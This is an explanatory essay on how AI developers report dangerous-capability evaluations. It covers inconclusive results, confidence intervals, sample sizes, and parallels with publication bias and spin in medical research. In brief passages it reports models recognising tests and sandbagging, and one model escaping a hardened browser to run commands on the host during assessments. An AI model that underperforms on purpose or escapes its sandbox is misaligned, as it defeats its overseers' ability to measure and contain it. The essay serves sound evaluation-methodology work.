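# Selective reporting of confident findings in AI safety evaluation summaries

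## From a dangerous-capability test to a published safety claim

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it on its own. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies that build the most capable models run them before releasing a new model and then publish an account of what they found. Governments, customers and researchers rely mostly on this account because outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, which often involve private questions and unreleased versions of the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that many of these accounts give too little detail on how the developer ran the tests and how the results shaped its judgement of the model.

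### The tests

The cheapest kind of test to run is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used one with 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments when it tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones. The benchmark measures the danger only indirectly. Someone who could not answer the questions would probably struggle to make a biological weapon, but making one takes more than answering questions.

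In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one in which Astra had to turn 20 recently disclosed security flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to do harmful work and judge the results. A human uplift trial measures how much the model improves people's performance by comparing those who have it with those who have only ordinary tools such as internet search, often with random assignment. This kind of trial comes closest to testing the actual worry, but it is slow and expensive.

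Finally, a developer may survey its own employees about how much a model speeds up their work or whether it could stand in for a colleague. These surveys are mainly relevant to the automation of AI research, where firm answers have become scarce. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that "confidently ruling out" its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

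All of these depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI treats every test score as a lower bound on what a model can do.

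### Frameworks, thresholds and reports

A test score has consequences because the developer has already published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each area of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model needs them even during development. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting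 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (a break-in by AI agents during a cybersecurity test) that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI still judged Astra by these definitions in September.

Other developers draw the lines differently. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the protections the company plans to have in place. If a model could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, the planned protections include filters on dangerous exchanges, restricted access and tighter security. Microsoft sorts models into four levels of risk. Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), first uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, as early signs, then calls for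 a deeper assessment that informs the decision to deploy.

The results appear in two kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests and risks. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the combined risk from all of a developer's models. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model.

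### From the plan to the headline

OpenAI staff first describe how a given harm could come about, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews and approves that description. Staff then choose tests and give each a pass mark, the score or finding at which the test counts as ruling a capability in or out. OpenAI calls this mark an "indicative threshold" and, according to its framework, sets it beforehand. The mark for the virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile.

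The developer's own staff also run most of the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that most of the evaluations were run in-house. Testers choose which version of the model to test and with which tools, and they often work to a launch date. McCaslin and colleagues describe intense time pressure and warn that it makes errors and misjudgements more likely.

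Then someone has to judge each result, and this is less mechanical than it sounds. To see whether Astra had reached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI ran four question benchmarks:

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
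| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reported that Astra scored above the mark on three of four tests, but without an adjustment for refusals it did so on only two. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge, so it counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper bound. On the tacit-knowledge test, this adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60, which is enough to put Astra above the mark. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests above the mark are saturated, meaning that recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

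OpenAI's staff compile the results in an internal Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence it has, including how sound the tests were, rather than just count passes. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who accept or reject it with oversight from a board committee.

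At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Under Anthropic's policy, the same two people decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

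As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the High threshold in biology because the evidence could not rule that out. It added that laboratory studies with human participants might still change this classification. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four other tests, three of them new, and called the pass marks for all four preliminary. Astra scored below all four marks, but came close on a test of predicting how well modified viruses assemble, with 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical". That may well be right, since Astra scored far below the marks on the other three tests, but the conclusion is worded as firm even though it depends on preliminary pass marks.

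The summary comes next, and it is all that many readers will see. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and its executive summary to four, so the developer has to choose what to leave out of the summary. In the Astra card, the opening paragraph of the section on dangerous capabilities states that OpenAI "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology. The word "precautionarily" appears only further down, with the details. The seven-point overview at the front of the card does not mention the biology verdict, perhaps because it was not news. OpenAI also published a version of the overview as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026).

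In that case, the shorter wording made the danger look more certain than the tests had shown. Simple mistakes can have the same effect. The executive summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, rated the alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low", while the body of the card rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

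The developer may also redact parts of the document before publication. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its results where necessary, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic's grounds for redaction include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and it promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification. There are good reasons to withhold the details of a bioweapons test, but a reader cannot tell whether the missing passage would have weakened the conclusion. Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer when a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this condition as a very high bar. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

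Developers also revise their cards after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it expanded the card's description of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. People who read the card on launch day, when interest was presumably highest, did not see that addition.

### What can happen to an unclear result

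A test can have three results. It can rule a capability out, meaning the evidence puts the model below the threshold. It can rule the capability in, meaning the model has reached the threshold. Or it can be inconclusive, perhaps because it has too few questions to distinguish the score from a nearby pass mark, or because it is faulty or saturated.

Headlines about dangerous-capability tests tend to have room for a finding that a model reached a threshold or did not, but not for an inconclusive result. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that its Safety Advisory Group had "determined" that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in any area. A developer with an inconclusive result has to choose how to report it.

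The developer can leave the result out. Readers then have no sign that the test took place, and outsiders find out only through someone else who knew of it, such as an external tester or a former employee. This makes omission the hardest of the developer's options to document, and any count of known cases will be too low.

A summary can present an uncertain result as settled while the doubt remains in a table or deep in the full document. Researchers who study scientific publishing use the term "spin" for wording that makes a result look firmer or more favourable than the data allow. Readers can detect it by comparing the summary with the body.

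A company can also report a result as inconclusive and act on it, as OpenAI did with Astra's skill at cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It then tested Astra further. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark of known security flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built the newer set of 20 V8 flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

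Developers do not always act on the results they disclose. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic reported this result in the executive summary and called it inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. The summary does not mention any precaution taken in response.

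Omission and the firmer headline are both forms of selective reporting, which means letting the content of a result influence whether, or how fully, it is reported. The question is whether doubt is dropped between the test and the headline more often than the evidence warrants, and in which direction. New evidence can justify a firmer claim, as it did when OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in under four weeks. A claim that becomes firmer without new evidence is suspicious.

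The commercially welcome result of a dangerous-capability test is usually "nothing dangerous found". A model that stays below a threshold needs no new safeguards and can be released on schedule, whereas OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Unlike a drug trial's sponsor, who hopes to find an effect, the developer hopes to find nothing, so the results most at risk of going unreported are those that suggest danger without proving it. Developers also have some incentive to report danger, since a benchmark that shows a model to be dangerous also shows it to be capable, and capability is what they sell. The Astra biology verdict and the mistake in the Mythos 5 summary both erred towards danger, so the direction of the bias should be checked case by case. Both also came to light because OpenAI and Anthropic publish so much, and outsiders have far less chance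 of catching such errors when a developer publishes little.

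## What makes a test result inconclusive

A model that fails a test may still have the capability being tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an asymmetry between most AI research, which tries to show what a system can do, and safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. One success proves that a model can write a working cyberattack, but a hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt or one more attempt might work. Failures can only set an upper limit on how capable the model is likely to be, and the result is inconclusive if that limit is too high to rule out the capability.

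Scientists often mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a statistically non-significant finding, meaning one where the data were too weak to demonstrate an effect. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that there was no effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect was real and the study had missed it. Psychologists still make this error after decades of warnings, so it would be surprising if AI developers, who have newer methods and launch deadlines, never made it.

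### Ruling out requires a margin

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheap new treatment works about as well as the standard one. No trial can show that the difference is exactly zero. As Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, researchers instead choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they would accept, and check where the confidence interval falls against it. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions.) In an equivalence trial, the whole interval must lie within the margin on both sides. In a non-inferiority trial, the interval only has to rule out the new treatment being worse by more than the margin. If the data establish neither a difference nor its absence, researchers are usually advised to call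 the trial inconclusive.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, gives an invented example about the heart rates of red deer, in which a difference of less than 10 beats a minute between two activities does not matter. A conventional test finds no significant difference (p = 0.245), and many researchers would report that there is no difference. But two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, reject a difference above +10 beats (p = 0.003) and fail to reject one below −10 (p = 0.437). Halsey concludes that the researcher needs more data.

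A few AI researchers test for equivalence. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measures whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it work in steps or alongside other models. It treats two conditions as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference between them lies within two percentage points of zero. Of its 12 benchmark comparisons, 4 met that standard.

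A dangerous-capability test resembles a non-inferiority trial because a score far below the pass mark is not a concern. The capability can be ruled out only if the upper confidence bound is below the mark, and ruled in only if the lower bound is above it. If the interval contains the mark, the result is inconclusive, whichever side of the mark the score falls on.

Epstein (2026) applies a three-way rule of this kind in *AusClinBench*, a test of how well models know Australian clinical rules. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval included the 95% threshold, so the verdict was "underpowered". At the same score, the test would need about 350 questions to put the whole interval below the threshold. Epstein also discloses raising the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results. The verdict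 here is the same at either threshold because the interval includes both, but a change like that could easily alter the verdict in another case.

### A worked example

Suppose a bioweapons test has 33 questions and a pass mark of 80%. That size is realistic. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private 33-question benchmark in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. The model answers 24 questions correctly, or 73%, which looks comfortably below the pass mark in a table of results.

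Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's formula for small tests like this one. With p̂ as the observed score, n as the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a score of 24 out of 33, the interval is centred on 70.4% and extends 14.6 points either way, from about 56% to 85%. The 80% pass mark is inside that range, so the result doesn't establish whether the model's long-run score is above or below it. A model that would get exactly 80% of such questions right in the long run would still score 24 or lower about one time in five.

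How many questions would be enough? A simpler formula, the normal approximation, puts the interval at p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n). The score is 7.3 points below the mark, so the second term has to be smaller than 0.073, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.727 \times 0.273}{0.0727^2} \approx 145$$

Wilson's formula would require only about 117. The simple version is useful for planning but poorly suited to reporting the results of small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The intervals also have zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

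Even with 145 questions, a model whose true rate is 73% would score above 73% about half the time by luck, and the interval would then cross the mark again. Statistical power is the probability that a test will reach the right conclusion when that conclusion is true. With 33 questions, the model would have to score 21 or lower to be ruled out, and a model with a true rate of 73% does that about one time in six. So the test was unlikely from the start to give a clear "no". Axelsson mentions 90% power as a common recommendation for non-inferiority trials, which in this example would take almost 400 questions. The number of questions needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the mark.

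The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided bound can also determine whether a result is inconclusive. On OpenAI's test of published lab protocols, which has 108 questions and a threshold of 54%, GPT-6 Astra scored 45.37% with refusals counted as correct. If each question is treated as one independent trial, Wilson's two-sided 95% interval reaches 54.8%, so the test does not rule out the capability. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 53.3%, which would rule it out. According to Axelsson, widely used reporting guidelines prefer the two-sided interval for most trials but accept a one-sided one in some situations, while the European Medicines Agency has argued for using only the two-sided interval. A developer that chooses between them after seeing the score can choose the one that gives the result it wants.

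These calculations treat every question as a separate piece of evidence, which usually overstates how much evidence there is. Test writers often produce families of questions from one template, and a model that fails one question in a family tends to fail the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions is less than a third of the actual number.

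Running 33 questions ten times does not provide as much evidence as running 330 different questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. Repeated runs reduce uncertainty about the first much more than about the second. The second is what matters for a dangerous capability, since no attacker will ask exactly those 33 questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a code evaluation in which an interval that pooled all the runs was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems.

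### When the model never succeeds

A score of zero can be inconclusive when a model has made only a few attempts. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 26%, so the result is consistent with a model that succeeds one time in four.

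The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this bound. After n attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) The estimate is a little high for ten attempts, at 30%, but nearly exact by 100. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a popular benchmark called AdvBench, its true rate could still be as high as one in 174. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a tester would need 2,995 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit had 2,100.

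In Kaur's analysis, clean results can still be informative. If the harm would show up in 1% of answers, 299 independent prompts are enough to meet the same standard, and seven of the eight suites are that large. For rare, catastrophic harms, however, no feasible number of prompts may be enough.

A low success rate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* shows that if a model failed some problems in every run, the data can barely limit how large a share of the problems it would solve given far more attempts than the testers made.

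The meaning of a zero result also depends on what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's were counts of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with the number of attempts depending on difficulty. The rule of three gives a different upper bound in each case, and a "0%" reported without counts may have been rounded down. For expert red-teaming, Kaur adds that a specialist who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful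 cases and an exact total.

### Doubts that no interval captures

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the test measures the wrong thing or the testers ran it badly, adding questions just narrows the interval around the wrong number.

Weak elicitation lowers a model's score, which makes a "ruled out" finding more likely. Similarly, a badly delivered treatment in a medical trial hides real differences and makes two treatments look equivalent. Axelsson points out that researchers who hope to find no difference therefore stand to gain from a sloppy trial. A developer who hopes to find no dangerous capability has the same incentive. One safeguard is a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and recording how often the procedure detects it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but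 almost never report the detection rate, without which readers cannot tell how reliable a negative result is.

A saturated test can make a model look more dangerous than it is or hide progress between models. If the test has a fixed pass mark, every recent model scores above it, dangerous or not. Developers may then stop relying on the test, as Anthropic did when it turned to a staff survey after its autonomy tests had saturated. In a comparison between models, saturation hides improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a single-answer multiple-choice virology test. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

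A test score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers saw moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the comparison favors the model on the virology test because the experts had taken the harder format. Omitting the human scores made the results look milder than they were. Comparing each model only with its predecessor also creates a risk that a series of small gains could cross a dangerous threshold without any one comparison looking worrying. Axelsson reports that critics of equivalence and non-inferiority trials sometimes use the term "biocreep" for a similar problem, in which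 each new treatment is almost as good as the previous one but the small losses add up.

A proxy task far from the real threat, such as a question benchmark, usually makes the danger look larger than it is. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". One benchmark tests whether a model can find errors planted in public lab protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Laboratory studies with human participants come closer to the threat, but they exaggerate the danger if the task is too simple or the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They can also understate it if they end after a few weeks, when a determined attacker would have carried on.

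A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which testers have measured in Claude Mythos 5.2. It might then behave more cautiously than with real users or underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Both make the model look safer than it is. Kaur notes that sandbagging also makes the positive control unreliable. If the reference model performs as well as it can and the model under test does not, the measured detection rate is too high and the "no" is weaker evidence than calculated.

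Finally, the grading may be wrong in either direction. Epstein found that one answer key came from an outdated 2017 review, so 19 of 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer. Two wrong keys among the leading model's 127 correct answers would change the verdict from undecided to "fails". Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that an AI grader with "substantial agreement" with human raters can still produce a false finding that looks highly significant.

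### Combining tests that disagree

Developers run several tests for each threshold, and the results often conflict, even for a harmless model. If four independent tests each have 90% power to clear such a model, all four will clear it only about 66% of the time. A developer that requires all the tests to agree will therefore face many unresolved cases. If it instead dismisses a conflicting result after seeing it, it is choosing its rule to fit the data.

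Counting passes and failures is a poor guide because the weight of a "no" depends on how the tests relate to the threat. If each test covers a step that the attacker must complete, a firm "no" on one step can outweigh strong results on all the others, provided the attacker cannot get past that step without the model. If the tests are different ways of measuring the same ability, a sound "yes" should normally outweigh a "no", since a test can more easily miss an ability than falsely detect one. The exception is a "yes" on an easy or saturated test, which is weak evidence.

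Some conflicts between test results disappear once the question is precise. Kaur distinguishes between whether a model can produce a harmful output at all and how often it does. One reproducible harmful output nearly settles whether it can, and a clean benchmark, with no harmful outputs, adds almost nothing. But the clean benchmark can be the stronger evidence about how often it does. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts provides about 1.4 times as much information as finding a single harmful answer.

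Several weak "no" results can add up to a strong one, but it takes many of them. In the earlier example of 520 clean prompts, suppose the question is whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or an acceptable one in 2,000. Kaur calculates that the riskier model is 77% as likely as the safer one to produce this result, so the result barely helps to tell them apart. Halsey cites a proposal to call evidence moderately strong when one hypothesis makes the data eight times as likely as the other does. Reaching that level would require eight such benchmarks, all clean and independent.

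It is hard to make tests independent of each other. Tests by the same team, with the same prompting methods and the same version of the model, share weaknesses. If poor elicitation caused the first negative result, it probably caused the others, and together they provide little more evidence than one. The extreme case is a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test. Kaur argues that the total information from all the tests is then limited by what that strategy reveals, but is not confident that limits of this kind can be applied to real safety arguments, which mix numbers with qualitative reasoning.

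Testers can make the same assumption when they split an attack into steps. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of three steps. Multiplying the three 26% bounds would put its chance of completing the whole attack below 2%. But this is valid only if success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, and a model that is better than expected at one step may well be better at all of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 bound that does not need this assumption. It is roughly 3 divided by the total number of attempts, so the 30 attempts here give 10%. This bound still requires each test to start from a situation like the one the model would reach on its own.

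Developers could avoid much of the argument by stating in advance which combination of results would change their minds. Reed and colleagues looked for such conditions in the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, but found no concrete ones.

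## What research on publication bias has measured

To measure how many results are missing from the published record, researchers need a list of studies compiled before the results came in, so that they can check what became of each one. Drug regulators and a few research programmes keep such lists. Researchers have compared them with the published record to find out how often studies go unpublished, how often authors replace the measure they had planned to use without saying so, and how often they present an unclear result as a success.

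### Results that never appear

To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will measure success, and submit the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for matching journal articles and wrote to the manufacturers about trials for which they found none.

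The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive. Turner and colleagues classed 24 of the rest as negative and 12 as "questionable", meaning the FDA considered them neither positive nor clearly negative. The questionable ones included trials in which the drug did not beat a placebo on the main measure but did on several others.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
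|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published six of the 12 questionable trials as successes and never published the other six. Of the 51 trials in the published articles, 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51% of the full set positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials, so the journals exaggerated a real effect.

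Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) located the stage at which results disappear by studying Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs researchers' survey experiments on nationally representative samples. TESS archives every experiment it runs. It also turns down most proposals and requires enough participants to detect a real effect, so poor quality is unlikely to explain why some experiments go unpublished.

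Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, emailing the researchers when they could not find a paper. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if the data supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
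| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Most null results never reached an editor. Once researchers had written a paper, null results were published almost as often as strong ones (10 of 17, compared with 56 of 87). Seventeen papers are too few to rule out bias by editors, but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, also attributes non-publication mainly to investigators and sponsors who never submit their null results.

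Twenty-six researchers who had a null result and wrote no paper explained why in detail. Fifteen thought a null result had no chance of publication, even when they found it interesting. Nine had prioritized other projects, and one of them wrote that the findings "were pretty inconclusive". The remaining two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Those two cases are troubling, but most of the others look like ordinary decisions about how to spend their time.

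Researchers wrote up nearly all of the mixed results and published about half, so ambiguity alone did not prevent publication. However, a mixed result in this sense is not quite the same as an inconclusive one. If the data support two out of four hypotheses, the researcher still has two findings to write about. An unclear result may be more likely to be published if its author can present part of it as a success. The antidepressant trials fit this explanation, since all six questionable trials published in journals appeared in articles that highlighted a favourable result.

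### Switching the measure

A clinical trial usually names a primary outcome in advance, which is the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. In the 11 antidepressant articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on that measure. Nine of the articles left the failed result out, and two placed it below a more favourable one. All 11 presented the favourable result as if it had been the primary outcome.

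Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked for changes to planned outcomes in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team compared each article with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of more than five per trial.

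Changing an outcome is not misconduct in itself, and Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct reporting. Even by this standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them.

The 87% figure covers every undeclared discrepancy, whether or not it made the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues did not measure how often the discrepancies favoured the treatment, but they cite a 2015 review in which eight studies had checked whether switching favoured statistically significant results. It did in half the trials, which the reviewers thought was probably an underestimate.

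Undeclared switching can make a capability test more likely to wrongly rule a capability out. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the pass mark, and the test has a 5% chance of wrongly ruling the capability out. If the developer can choose among five independent versions of the test after seeing the results, the chance that at least one gives a false "ruled out" is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The increase would be smaller for five ways of scoring the same answers, because their results would be correlated. In either case, readers who see only the chosen version cannot correct for the increase.

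### Spin

Authors can also report the planned measure accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome that was not statistically significant. Two readers checked each of these for spin, meaning wording that promoted the treatment's benefits or drew attention away from the non-significant result.

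| Part of the article | Reports with spin |
|---|---|
| Results section of the main text | 29% |
| Discussion | 43% |
| Conclusions of the main text | 50% |
| Conclusions of the abstract | 58% |
| Title | 18% |

Spin became more common as the text moved from the data towards the part that busy readers turn to first, except in the title, which has little room for claims. The same authors wrote the results section and the abstract from the same data. Deciding what counts as spin takes judgement, but every row covers the same set of articles, so a strict or lenient reader would affect them all.

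Spin also affects experts' judgment. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, Boutron and colleagues later randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read the abstract of a cancer trial with a non-significant primary outcome, written either with or without spin. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial, although many of the participants ran or reviewed trials themselves.

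### How the mechanisms combine

The antidepressant figures show how much missing trials and relabelled trials each distorted the results. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, so non-publication alone raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%. Presenting 11 negative or questionable trials as positive raised it again, to 94%. A reader who found every missing trial but trusted the published articles would still have counted 49 successes in 74 trials (66%), so about a third of the distortion would have remained.

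Psychologists have tried to prevent publication bias with registered reports, in which the journal reviews the question and method and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

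Non-publication alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. Suppose 44% of the hypotheses psychologists test turn out to be right, and null results are published about a third as often as positive ones, as they were in TESS. Positive results would then make up about 70% of the literature. For that share to reach 96%, null results would have to be published only about one-thirtieth as often. Switched outcomes and flexible analysis could account for some of the rest, as could a difference in the hypotheses, since researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced bias a plausible explanation, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the gap it explains.

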